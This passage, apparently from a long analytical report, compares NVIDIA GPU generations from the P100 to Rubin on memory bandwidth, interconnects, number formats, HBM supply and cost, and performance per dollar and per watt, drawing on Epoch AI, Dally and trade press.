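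Short wires also save energy. Ma and Patterson roughly estimate that an HBM4 stack moves 41 gigabytes per second per watt, compared with 4 for a module of DDR5, the usual memory in servers and PCs. HBM delivers more bytes at a time, but it does not shorten the wait for the first byte, which is 10 to 100 nanoseconds for both.

The table follows NVIDIA's largest GPUs since the P100, its first with HBM. The pin speeds follow from the other columns.

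| Year | GPU | Memory | Stacks | Data pins | Gigabits per second per pin | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | P100 | HBM2 | 4 | 4,096 | 1.4 | 0.73 |
| 2017 | V100 | HBM2 | 4 | 4,096 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 2020 | A100 (80 gigabytes) | HBM2E | 5 | 5,120 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | H100 | HBM3 | 5 | 5,120 | 5.2 | 3.35 |
| 2024 | B200 (Blackwell) | HBM3E | 8 | 8,192 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
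| 2026 | Rubin | HBM4 | 8 | 16,384 | 9.4 | 19.2 |

Memory bandwidth rose 26-fold from the P100 to Rubin. Faster pins contributed a factor of 6.6, and doubling both the number of stacks and the pins on each stack contributed a factor of two each.

#### Rubin's changing specification

NVIDIA announced Rubin in 2025 with 13 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. According to SemiAnalysis, it later asked its memory suppliers for much faster pins than the HBM4 standard requires, to catch up with AMD's planned MI450. The target rose to 22 terabytes per second, which needs about 10.7 gigabits per second per pin. SemiAnalysis reported that suppliers were struggling to reach this speed, and it expected the first chips to deliver close to 20 terabytes per second.

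In October 2026 NVIDIA lowered the figure to 19.2. It also cut the specified speed of Rubin's chip-to-chip links from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second, and the specified memory bandwidth of a smaller eight-GPU system by 26%. According to the Brazilian site TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), NVIDIA said the old numbers were preliminary targets and the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production. NVIDIA added that outside benchmarks had already used the production speeds.

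Amir (2026) presented the cut as forced in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. NVIDIA has not said whether trouble making or obtaining HBM4 caused the cut, according to *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* on the Hungarian site PCWPlus. The earlier reports of struggling suppliers make that the most likely explanation. For the model with 100 billion weights, the change lowers the ceiling from about 390 passes per second to 340. Even so, Rubin's memory is 2.4 times as fast as Blackwell's and almost 50% faster than NVIDIA first promised.

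### Has memory fallen behind arithmetic?

Engineers call the growing gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed the memory wall. In its 2023 survey, Epoch AI found that the FP32 speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory bandwidth doubled only about every 4.1 years. At those rates, the number of operations a chip can do per byte it fetches from memory doubles about every five years.

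On recent chips, the answer depends on the number format:

| GPU | Format | Peak throughput (quadrillion operations per second) | Bytes per 1,000 operations | Numbers per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | FP16 | 0.125 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| H100 | FP16 | 0.99 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| H100 | FP8 | 1.98 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Rubin | BF16 | 4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Rubin | FP8 | 17.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Rubin | NVFP4 | 35 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

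With each chip in its shortest format, the numbers available per operation fell 3.7-fold from the V100 to Rubin (last column), so a job has to use each number it fetches about 3.7 times as often to keep the multipliers busy. The bytes available per operation fell 13-fold, but this exaggerates the problem because a byte holds more numbers in a shorter format.

From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic became four times as fast and memory bandwidth 5.7 times as high. Rubin therefore has more bandwidth per 16-bit operation than the H100, though less than the V100. Ma and Patterson expected the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth to keep growing, but from the H100 to Rubin it grew only in the shorter formats, where Rubin's wider tensor cores added far more speed.

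The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has not widened every year. Blackwell Ultra does NVFP4 arithmetic 50% faster than Blackwell with the same memory bandwidth, so the ratio fell from 0.80 to 0.53 bytes per 1,000 operations. Rubin's ratio is about the same, at 0.55.

### Links that let chips share their memory

A group of chips can work on the same token and read the model's weights in parallel. If the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6's weights fitted into the memory of a single Blackwell GPU, it would need 62 milliseconds to read them. When 72 GPUs each hold and read a share, reading them takes 0.87 milliseconds. The GPUs have to exchange partial results in every layer, so they need fast links.

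According to Epoch AI, the usual connection for add-in cards, PCI Express, improved slowly, from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023. NVIDIA therefore developed its own link, NVLink, which on the H100 was seven times as fast as PCI Express. It also built switches that let every GPU in a group reach every other at full speed. The speeds in this table combine both directions, so an H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second while it receives 450.

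| GPU | NVLink speed per GPU (gigabytes per second) | GPUs in a typical domain | Total link speed of the domain (terabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth ÷ link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 160 | 8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| V100 | 300 | 8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| A100 | 600 | 8 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| H100 | 900 | 8 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Blackwell | 1,800 | 72 | 130 | 4.4 |
| Rubin | 3,000 | 72 | 216 | 6.4 |

The total link speed of a domain rose 30-fold from the H100 to Rubin. Most of that came from connecting nine times as many GPUs, since the speed of each GPU's links rose only 3.3-fold.

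Link bandwidth has fallen further behind arithmetic speed than memory bandwidth has. The V100's links can carry 2.4 bytes for every 1,000 FP16 operations, the H100's 0.91 and Rubin's 0.75. Rubin's figure drops to 0.09 when measured against its NVFP4 speed.

Zhao and Liu rank links behind memory bandwidth and memory capacity as a bottleneck for running models, because the results that chips pass to each other are small compared with the weights and rarely fill an NVLink connection. Links are getting closer to being a limit as larger models are split across more chips. Training puts more load on the links because the chips also have to combine their gradients and share the updated weights.

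When messages are small, latency matters more than bandwidth. A layer's output for one token might be 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 16 kilobytes. A Rubin GPU could send that in about 11 nanoseconds, much less time than the message takes to pass through the switch and the software at either end. Ma and Patterson argue that designers of inference chips should therefore prioritize low latency over high bandwidth, for instance by using networks with fewer hops between chips.

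Epoch AI's best fit to its tests included a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token for communication, scheduling and uneven loads. That is almost six times as long as a Blackwell rack takes to read Kimi K2.6's weights. The delay limits each user to 200 tokens per second, however fast the memory is, unless speculative decoding produces several tokens per pass.

#### Beyond 72 accelerators

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* describes a larger domain that NVIDIA previewed in 2025, with 576 Rubin GPUs. That number counts silicon dies, and each package holds several. Under the same naming scheme, NVIDIA called the Rubin rack with 72 packages the NVL144, so the larger system would have had four times as many dies, not eight times. NVIDIA has since changed its plans.

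Google instead connects its TPUs directly to their neighbors in a grid. The largest group grew from 256 chips with the TPU v2 to 9,216 with the TPU v7. A message to a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between, so such a group acts less like a single chip than 72 GPUs connected through a switch do.

### Which of these gains can happen again

Moving memory into the processor's package is a one-time gain. It replaced hundreds of data pins with thousands, and the memory is now a few millimeters from the processor, so there is little distance left to save except by stacking one on top of the other.

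The gains since then look repeatable so far. The peak bandwidth of one stack rose in every generation:

| Generation | Year | Data pins | Gigabits per second per pin | Bandwidth per stack (gigabytes per second) | Gain over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 2.4-fold |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 1.5-fold |
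| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 1.8-fold |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 1.5-fold |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 1.6-fold |

These figures from Ma and Patterson are the maximum for each generation, and GPUs often run their memory slower. But Rubin's pins are about 17% faster than the 8 gigabits per second listed here. The bandwidth of a stack rose 16-fold in 13 years, or about 24% a year, and the latest increase between generations was larger than two of the four before it.

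HBM4 gained its bandwidth by doubling the number of pins, while the speed of each pin fell. For a decade, designers had raised only the speed, and they added pins when the speed became hard to increase. Rubin's missed target suggests that increasing both at once is difficult.

Several physical limits make further steps harder. One is the length of the processor's edge, which engineers call the shoreline, where the wires to the HBM stacks leave the chip. A single exposure can print a chip of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, and an HBM stack is about 11 millimeters wide, so three stacks fit along each long side. Blackwell and Rubin fit eight by putting two large chips side by side. Doubling a processor's width and height quadruples the arithmetic it can do but only doubles its edge, and smaller transistors don't lengthen the edge at all, so designers have to get more bandwidth out of every millimeter.

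Stack height is also limited. The maximum rose from 4 layers in the first generation to 16 in HBM3E, and it remains 16 in HBM4. Extra layers mainly add capacity, but they also let the interface read from more cells at once. Each added layer makes the stack harder to manufacture, and heat from the lower layers has to escape through the ones above.

That heat grows with bandwidth. An HBM4 stack draws about 40 watts to deliver 1.6 terabytes per second, by Ma and Patterson's estimate. At the same efficiency, Rubin's 19.2 terabytes per second would take about 470 watts, two-thirds of what an entire H100 draws, and doubling the bandwidth again would take more than 900 watts for memory alone.

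DRAM density is growing more slowly than it used to. Manufacturers once quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three to six years, but the quadrupling from 8 gigabits in 2014 to 32 gigabits will take more than ten, according to Ma and Patterson. As a result, each additional gigabyte takes more silicon than it would have at the old pace.

Expanding the link domain from 8 GPUs to 72 meant moving from one server to a whole rack, and another increase of that size would mean connecting several racks. Electrical signals fade as they travel through copper, and they fade over shorter distances when they switch faster. Faster copper links therefore have to be shorter, which makes it hard to increase both link speed and domain size. Optical links could span racks, but they have their own drawbacks.

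Once tensor cores and lower precision stop adding speed, memory bandwidth should fall behind arithmetic speed much more slowly. FP32 speed, which includes neither gain, rose about 35% a year in Epoch AI's 2023 survey, while bandwidth per memory stack grew about 29% a year from the P100 to Rubin. At those rates, the gap would widen by only about 5% a year.

### Cost and supply

More bandwidth usually means more memory chips, and memory already makes up most of the cost of an accelerator's components. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated memory's share at 63% for the chips that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon produced in the last quarter of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. The processor silicon's share stayed at 13 to 14%. If the errors in the cost estimates all pushed memory's share the same way, it could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%. These are shares of component costs, not of the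 prices customers pay, which include the chip designers' profits.

If HBM accounts for 63% of a chip's component cost, doubling the HBM to double bandwidth would raise that cost by 63%, before paying for a larger package. Tensor cores and shorter numbers multiplied chip speed without a comparable increase in materials. Adding bandwidth therefore improves performance per dollar less than those changes did, unless memory gets cheaper. So far HBM bandwidth has been getting more expensive, while the cost per unit of bandwidth of DDR4, an older kind of server memory, fell by more than half from 2022 to 2025. Prices of all kinds of memory surged in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the two trends to keep diverging in the long run.

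Part of the rise in memory's share comes from greater capacity rather than higher speed. NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. A Blackwell Ultra rack has 54% more memory than a Blackwell rack but the same bandwidth.

Supply has been as much of a problem as cost. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the same four companies used over 90% of the world's HBM and of the advanced packaging that joins it to processors, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon. Memory and packaging therefore limited how many AI chips the industry could make, whereas manufacturers could have bought more processor silicon by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. Epoch AI expects processor silicon to become scarcer too as Rubin and other chips move to a newer manufacturing process.

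Packaging was the tighter limit in late 2024 and early 2025. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which does most of it, then expanded its capacity, and HBM became the bottleneck. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites estimates by the market research firm TrendForce that the packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20% of demand early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. But chips did not become easier to get, because HBM was still short.

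Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. The shortage has also affected other industries. In June 2026, American trade associations for carmakers, medical device makers and others asked the US government to act on it, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

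The shortage may already be affecting chip designs. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 (*Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*) that NVIDIA was testing versions of its next GPU with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory, a third less than Rubin has, and with HBM4 instead of a newer generation. The final product may differ, but the tests show that a bandwidth gain can be delayed even when it is physically possible.

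Despite the shortage, the AI chips shipped from 2022 to the end of 2025 had a combined memory bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes per second, and the total was growing 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The growth estimate ranges from 4.0-fold to 4.5-fold, depending on which versions of each chip are assumed to have sold best. Total computing power grew more slowly, at 3.4-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026.

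Most of this growth came from making more chips. The memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's largest GPU rose about 1.55-fold a year from the H100 to Rubin. If chips in general improved at that rate, the number shipped would have had to grow about 2.6-fold a year to account for the rest. Growth in shipments depends on factories and spending, and it is weak evidence of how much faster a single chip's memory can still become.

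## How much each source contributed and how fast chips improve without them

Lower-precision numbers and matrix instructions account for between half and three-quarters of the rise in GPU speed over the decade from 2012, depending on the counting method. At a fixed 16-bit precision, NVIDIA's largest GPU still became about 47% faster each year from 2017 to 2026. Much of that gain came from larger packages that draw more power, and speed per watt rose only 17% to 20% a year.

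### Dally's two breakdowns

In 2023, Dally split a 1,000-fold rise in GPU speed over ten years into four factors. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the period to twelve years, which brought in the Blackwell B200 and raised the total to 5,000-fold. Spread evenly over the period, each factor implies a yearly rate:

| Source | Gain over 10 years | Per year | Gain over 12 years | Per year |
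|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32% | 32 | 33% |
| Complex instructions (dot products and matrices) | 12.5 | 29% | 12.5 | 23% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 10% | 3 | 10% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 7% | 2 | 6% |
| Two dies in one package | | | 2 | 6% |
| All together | 1,000 | 100% | 4,800 | 103% |

Better manufacturing increased speed by about 10% a year in both versions. At that rate, speed doubles every seven and a half years, while all the sources together doubled it every year.

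The two lists differ by the gains Blackwell added. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers gave a factor of 2, the second die another 2, and the manufacturing process 1.2, for a combined factor of 4.8.

Dally explained how he arrived at the factors in a talk at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). He measured the gain from manufacturing in performance per watt and got threefold, although the process names, 28 and 4 nanometers, suggest sevenfold. He called the names "a little bit made up" and pointed out that the spacing of the metal wires on the chip shrank slightly less than threefold.

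Dally measured the gain from number formats in energy. Halving the bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter, so going from FP32 to 8 bits gives a 16-fold gain. He described the step from 8 bits to 4 as worth almost another fourfold, but counted it as only twofold in his total of 32, which matches the speed Blackwell gained from that step.

These estimates are rounded and not quite consistent. Dally puts the rise in energy efficiency over the twelve years at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the rise in speed, so the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X. The second die accounts for a factor of two. The other four factors multiply to 2,400, almost twice the efficiency gain, so at least one of them is too high if it is meant to measure energy savings.

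### Why the split depends on the method

Published chip speeds split the same 1,000-fold gain differently. The K20X did 3.9 trillion FP32 operations per second, and the H100's ordinary units do 67 trillion, 17 times as many. The H100's tensor cores do 2 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, 30 times as many as its ordinary units do on FP32. Counting skipped zeros doubles that to 4 quadrillion. The three factors, 17, 30 and 2, multiply to about 1,000.

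Because the gains from each source multiply, their shares are easier to compare in doublings. A 1,000-fold gain is about ten doublings. Number formats and instructions contribute 7.6 of them in Dally's version (16 × 12.5 = 200-fold) and 4.9 in the version based on published speeds (30-fold). Apart from sparsity, everything else contributes 2.5-fold in Dally's version and 17-fold in the other.

Power and area explain part of the difference. The 17-fold rise in FP32 speed includes NVIDIA's gains from letting chips draw more power and fitting more arithmetic units into them, and Dally's 2023 list has no entry for either. Comparing published speeds also has a weakness, because they depend on how much of each chip NVIDIA gives to ordinary units. It gave them less of the B200, so their FP32 speed fell to 62 trillion operations per second, and the same calculation for that chip attributes a 161-fold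 gain to formats and tensor cores.

The gain from each source also depends on the others. In Dally's figures, an ordinary FP32 multiply-add uses about 34.6 picojoules, 30 for overhead and 4.6 for arithmetic. Switching to FP16 lowers the total to 31.5, a saving of 9%. In a matrix instruction with 64 multiply-adds, the overhead is only about half a picojoule each, so the same switch cuts the total per multiply-add from 5.1 to 2.0, a factor of 2.6. Shorter numbers saved little energy until matrix instructions had removed most of the overhead, so any split of the gain between the two depends on an arbitrary choice of which to count first.

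### What the 5,000-fold figure counts

NVIDIA's blog presents the 1,000-fold rise as a gain in the performance of a single GPU on AI inference. According to Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, the magazine IEEE Spectrum gave the trend its name, after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang. What Dally's chart plots is the highest published speed of each chip in whatever format made it fastest. This table adds Rubin, with NVIDIA's own rating:

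| Year | GPU | Highest rating (trillion operations per second) | Format | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | K20X | 3.9 | FP32 | |
| 2015 | M40 | 6.8 | FP32 | 1.7 |
| 2016 | P100 | 21 | FP16 | 3.1 |
| 2017 | V100 | 125 | FP16, tensor cores | 5.9 |
| 2018 | Quadro RTX 8000 | 261 | 8-bit integers | 2.1 |
| 2020 | A100 | 1,248 | 8-bit integers, sparse | 4.8 |
| 2022 | H100 | 4,000 | FP8, sparse | 3.2 |
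| 2024 | B200 | 20,000 | FP4, sparse | 5.0 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 50,000 | NVFP4, sparse | 2.5 |

The chart labels every value as 8-bit operations, although only three of its chips reached their rating in 8 bits. It counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. The last four values also count operations skipped because of zeros, a feature called sparsity that few developers have used to get more speed. Without sparsity, the gain is about 500-fold up to the H100 and about 2,500-fold up to the B200.

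By Dally's measure, Rubin is about 12,700 times as fast as the K20X but only 2.5 times as fast as the B200, which came out two years earlier. That is a gain of 58% a year, compared with a doubling every year from 2012 to 2024. With sparsity left out, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B200, a gain of 87% a year. Like the H100, Rubin raised the top speed rating without using a shorter number format.

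Coverage of Rubin often gives a larger number. *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72* (Philpot, 2026) lists Rubin at five times Blackwell's inference speed, 50 quadrillion operations per second against 10. This compares a sparse specification for Rubin with a dense one for Blackwell.

Peak speed does not account for memory bandwidth or for how much of the peak a program reaches. Bandwidth rose only 26-fold from the P100 to Rubin, while the highest rated speed rose about 2,400-fold. Dally showed results from MLPerf, a set of standard tests of how long a system takes to train a given model. Better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast within two and a half years, and the H100 reached up to 6.7 times the speed of the first A100 results. If both maxima come from the same test, the H100 itself accounted for a gain of about 2.7-fold, a little less than the 3.2-fold rise in rated speed.

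Dally estimates that the operations needed to train a leading model rose about 10 million-fold over the period. The 5,000-fold gain accounts for part of that growth, and the remaining factor of 2,000 came from using thousands of GPUs at once.

### Averages over many chips

Dally's figures describe one company's best chips. Epoch AI tracks accelerators from many makers and finds that their speed on 16-bit numbers has grown 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Speed on 32-bit numbers (FP32) has followed a similar trend.

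The FP16 trend should exclude gains from tensor cores, but it includes some. Epoch AI's FP16 series lists the H100 at 134 trillion operations per second, the speed of its ordinary units, but the B200 at 2.2 quadrillion, the speed of its tensor cores. The series therefore jumps 17-fold within two years, while tensor cores became 2.3 times as fast, so some of the trend's 36% annual growth is a one-time gain. Elsewhere, Epoch AI has estimated that raw speed grows about 20% a year. The choice of chips and years probably explains much of the difference.

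To measure what shorter formats and tensor cores added, Epoch AI fitted a separate trend line to the speeds in each format and averaged the distance between that line and the one for FP32 on ordinary units:

| Format | Average gain over FP32 |
|---|---|
| TF32 (19 bits) | 6 |
| FP16 or BF16 in tensor cores | 11 |
| 8-bit integers | 13 |

8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on a typical chip, but the gap here is only 11 against 13 because the lines cover different sets of chips. The 8-bit series includes several small, low-power chips for running models, such as NVIDIA's Tesla P4 of 2016 and Huawei's Ascend 310, which lower its average.

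The same page lists the H100 as 59 times as fast on 8-bit integers as in FP32, but its data table gives 2 quadrillion and 67 trillion operations per second, a ratio of 30. Sparsity explains the difference. Dally lists the H100 at 2 quadrillion dense and 4 quadrillion sparse 8-bit operations per second, and the sparse rate is about 59 times 67 trillion. The ratio of 30 applies to models without pruned weights.

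Epoch AI's averages rest on the assumption that the trend lines run roughly parallel, and it says this has held so far. On NVIDIA's largest GPUs it has not:

| GPU | FP32, ordinary units (trillion operations per second) | FP16, tensor cores (trillion operations per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16 | 125 | 8 |
| A100 | 19 | 312 | 16 |
| H100 | 67 | 990 | 15 |
| B200 | 62 | 2,250 | 36 |
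| Rubin | 130 | 4,000 | 31 |

An average of 11 therefore understates what a buyer of a current GPU gains from tensor cores. It also mixes a one-time technical gain with a choice about how to divide up the chip.

Epoch AI estimates that the new number formats and tensor cores supplied about half of the improvement since they appeared. Published speeds give the same split, because the 30-fold gain from these sources is about five of the ten doublings in a 1,000-fold gain. Dally attributes three-quarters to them, partly because he starts from energy use.

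### The same format at both ends

Comparing two chips in the same number format removes the gain from shorter numbers. The V100 of 2017 is a good starting point because it already had tensor cores and most of the gain from matrix instructions. According to Dally, instruction overhead has since fallen from 22% to about 11%, which saves only 10% to 15% of the energy.

The V100 does 125 trillion FP16 operations per second. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 4 quadrillion in FP16 and 35 quadrillion in dense NVFP4. Rubin is therefore 32 times as fast if both chips use 16 bits and 280 times as fast if each uses its shortest format. Over nine years, those gains average 47% and 87% a year, respectively. The 8.75-fold difference between them comes from running Rubin on 4-bit numbers.

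The 32-fold gain still includes the effect of a bigger package. Rubin has two dies and the V100 has one, and each die is near the largest size that a single exposure can print. Dividing by two leaves a 16-fold gain per die, or 36% a year.

Power has risen more than the amount of silicon. NVIDIA rated the V100 at 300 watts, the A100 at 400 and the H100 at 700. Its specification page for Rubin lists no power figure for the GPU, but Philpot reports two settings, about 1,800 and 2,300 watts. At those settings, Rubin draws 6 to 7.7 times as much power as the V100, and its 16-bit speed per watt is only 4.2 to 5.3 times as high. Dividing speed by both the number of dies and power would count the second die twice, because the total power already includes it.

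Repeating the calculation for later chips and for 8-bit numbers gives quite different rates. The A100 does 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, and Rubin does 17.5 quadrillion in FP8:

| Comparison | Format | Gain | Per year | Gain per die | Gain per watt | Per watt, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to Rubin, 9 years | 16 bits | 32 | 47% | 16 | 4.2–5.3 | 17–20% |
| A100 to Rubin, 6 years | 16 bits | 12.8 | 53% | 6.4 | 2.2–2.8 | 14–19% |
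| A100 to Rubin, 6 years | 8 bits | 28 | 74% | 14 | 4.9–6.2 | 30–36% |
| H100 to Rubin, 4 years | 16 bits | 4.0 | 42% | 2.0 | 1.2–1.6 | 5–12% |
| H100 to Rubin, 4 years | 8 bits | 8.8 | 72% | 4.4 | 2.7–3.4 | 28–36% |

For the same chips, the 8-bit rows show about twice as much growth in performance per watt as the 16-bit rows. On the A100 and the H100, 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, but on Rubin it is 4.4 times as fast because the tensor cores are wider. Developers who have moved to FP8 get the higher rate of improvement, while those whose models still need BF16 have seen almost no gain per watt since the H100.

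Strictly speaking, the 8-bit rows that start from the A100 aren't a fixed-format comparison either, because they compare integers with floating-point numbers. Rubin is 60% slower than the A100 on 8-bit integers, so when a chip favors some formats over others, the result of a fixed-format comparison depends heavily on the format chosen. The 16-bit figures are the most useful baseline for gains that don't depend on shorter numbers, though they are probably somewhat too low for current work.

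At the opposite extreme, Rubin is 8 times as fast as the V100 at FP32 on ordinary units, a gain of 26% a year. Gain per watt would be meaningless here because most of Rubin's silicon sits idle.

Large buyers will probably run Rubin closer to the lower of its two power settings. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data center, which is 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of the processors, switches and cooling. By Philpot's figures, a rack of 72 GPUs takes about 190 kilowatts at the lower setting and 230 at the higher, or 2,600 and 3,200 watts per GPU. NVIDIA's plan therefore doesn't provide enough power for the higher setting. This makes the upper end of each per-watt range more likely, provided that Rubin reaches its rated speed at the lower setting. NVIDIA's specifications don't make clear whether it does.

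### Performance per dollar

A faster chip lowers the cost of computing only if its price rises more slowly than its speed. Epoch AI used sales and prices for 24 AI chips to estimate how much performance buyers got for the average dollar they spent in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave this rate in November 2026.

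Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips grew to a majority of spending. Chips bought in 2024 offered on average 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. The 49% trend therefore comes largely from one change of generation. Using only the first and last quarters gives a growth rate of 40% a year, from 560 billion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar.

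#### Does the measure remove the gain from shorter numbers?

Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. The H100 does 0.99 quadrillion operations per second in 16 bits and 1.98 quadrillion in 8 bits, and both come to about 15.8 quadrillion bit-operations per second. So the usual doubling of speed when the bits halve doesn't count as an improvement on this measure.

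When performance is measured in bit-operations (operations times bit width), a chip scores higher in a shorter format if halving the bit width more than doubles its speed. Blackwell Ultra does 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, or 40 quadrillion bit-operations, and 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, or 60 quadrillion bit-operations. Epoch AI states that the GB300, the rack version of Blackwell Ultra, has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 at 5.5 times the price. The P100 does 9.3 trillion FP32 operations per second, so that ratio matches only the 4-bit figure, while the 16-bit figure gives about 134 times. The choice of format will matter more for Rubin, which reaches 64 quadrillion bit-operations per second in 16 bits and 140 quadrillion in 8 or 4 bits.

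This measure still includes the full one-time gain from tensor cores, but that gain doesn't inflate the recent trend much because every chip in the data already has matrix units.

#### Prices and margins

The H100's performance per dollar rose from 0.80 in early 2023 to 1.00 at the end of 2025, on a scale where 1 is the H100 at its 2025 price. The chip was the same throughout. Its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, and inflation did the rest. Buyers' choices changed the average as well:

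| Chip | Performance per dollar, late 2025 (H100 = 1) | Price that Epoch AI used |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 (NVIDIA) | 1.00 | sale price |
| GB200 (NVIDIA Blackwell) | 1.76 | sale price |
| GB300 (NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra) | 2.33 | sale price |
| Trainium2 (Amazon) | 4.38 | cost of procurement |
| TPU v6e (Google) | 5.88 | cost of procurement |

The last two rows look far better partly because of how Epoch AI priced them. NVIDIA sells its chips to outside customers, so its prices include a relatively high profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers and pay their manufacturing partners a smaller margin, so an outside buyer would not get a TPU at that cost.

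Changes in profit margins can also move the trend without any change in the hardware. If NVIDIA faced more competition and halved its profit on each chip, performance per dollar would jump once. If big buyers shifted more spending to their own chips, average performance per dollar would climb for as long as the shift lasted. NVIDIA can also keep part of a new generation's gain by charging more. The GB200 does 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100 and 1.76 times as many per dollar, so it costs about 1.4 times as much. Epoch AI's prices leave out the rest of the server, and its speeds are peak figures.

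Better performance per dollar explains only a small part of the growth in computing used for AI training. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The remaining growth of about 1.4-fold a year comes from cheaper computing, and is roughly a quarter of the total when counted in doublings.

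### Energy efficiency

Dally's 1,250-fold gain in efficiency over twelve years works out to 81% a year, but it includes gains from shorter formats and sparsity. With the number format held fixed, performance per watt improved much more slowly, by 14% to 20% a year in 16 bits over the longer periods and by about 30% to 36% a year in 8 bits.

OpenAI's growth provides a rough check on the 8-bit figures. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about 4-fold a year. Computing per watt therefore rose by about a third each year, which is close to those figures. But Epoch AI estimated computing power from data center power by allowing for better hardware, so the gain reflects its assumptions about the chips. The gain is also an average across old and new GPUs, so it depends on how quickly OpenAI replaces or adds to them.

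### Capacity to run agents

Peak speed can understate progress as well as overstate it. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) estimated that the amount of AI agent work the world's chips could support grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

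The estimate uses an index from Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which combines arithmetic speed, memory and communication between chips. Newer chips account for most of the difference. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

Links between chips probably matter a great deal here, because memory bandwidth per GPU grew only about as fast as arithmetic. From the H100 to the B200, 8-bit speed rose about 2.3-fold and bandwidth 2.4-fold. Suppose a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes and every user should get 50 tokens per second, which allows 20 milliseconds per token. Eight linked H100s need 18.7 milliseconds just to read the weights, which leaves 1.3 milliseconds to read the users' caches. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs reads the weights in 0.9 milliseconds and has about 19 left for the caches. Operators can narrow this gap by spreading a model over several H100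 servers on a slower network.

If this explanation is right, a good part of the extra growth came from increasing the number of linked GPUs in a group from 8 to 72. Rubin's groups also have 72 GPUs, so group size will not add to its gain.

NVIDIA projects that Rubin racks will produce up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell racks, at a tenth of the cost per token, when running a version of Kimi K2 given 32,000 tokens of input and writing 8,000. No single chip specification improved that much. Dense NVFP4 speed rose 3.5-fold, memory bandwidth 2.4-fold and link speed 1.7-fold. NVIDIA chose the test, which represents highly interactive use, where Blackwell has to work with small batches. Its projection for training is closer to the specifications. It expects a large mixture-of-experts model to need a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as Blackwell GPUs to train in one month.

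## Candidates for the next gains

No candidate close to production improves the efficiency of arithmetic as much as lower precision and matrix units did. Newer manufacturing processes could improve performance per watt about 1.5-fold by 2028. Most of the other candidates speed up data delivery rather than arithmetic. Some of the largest advertised gains come from packages that use more silicon and power.

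To judge which gains can repeat, it helps to ask whether a limit is in sight, how much gain remains before that limit, and whether each step makes the next one harder.

### Newer manufacturing processes

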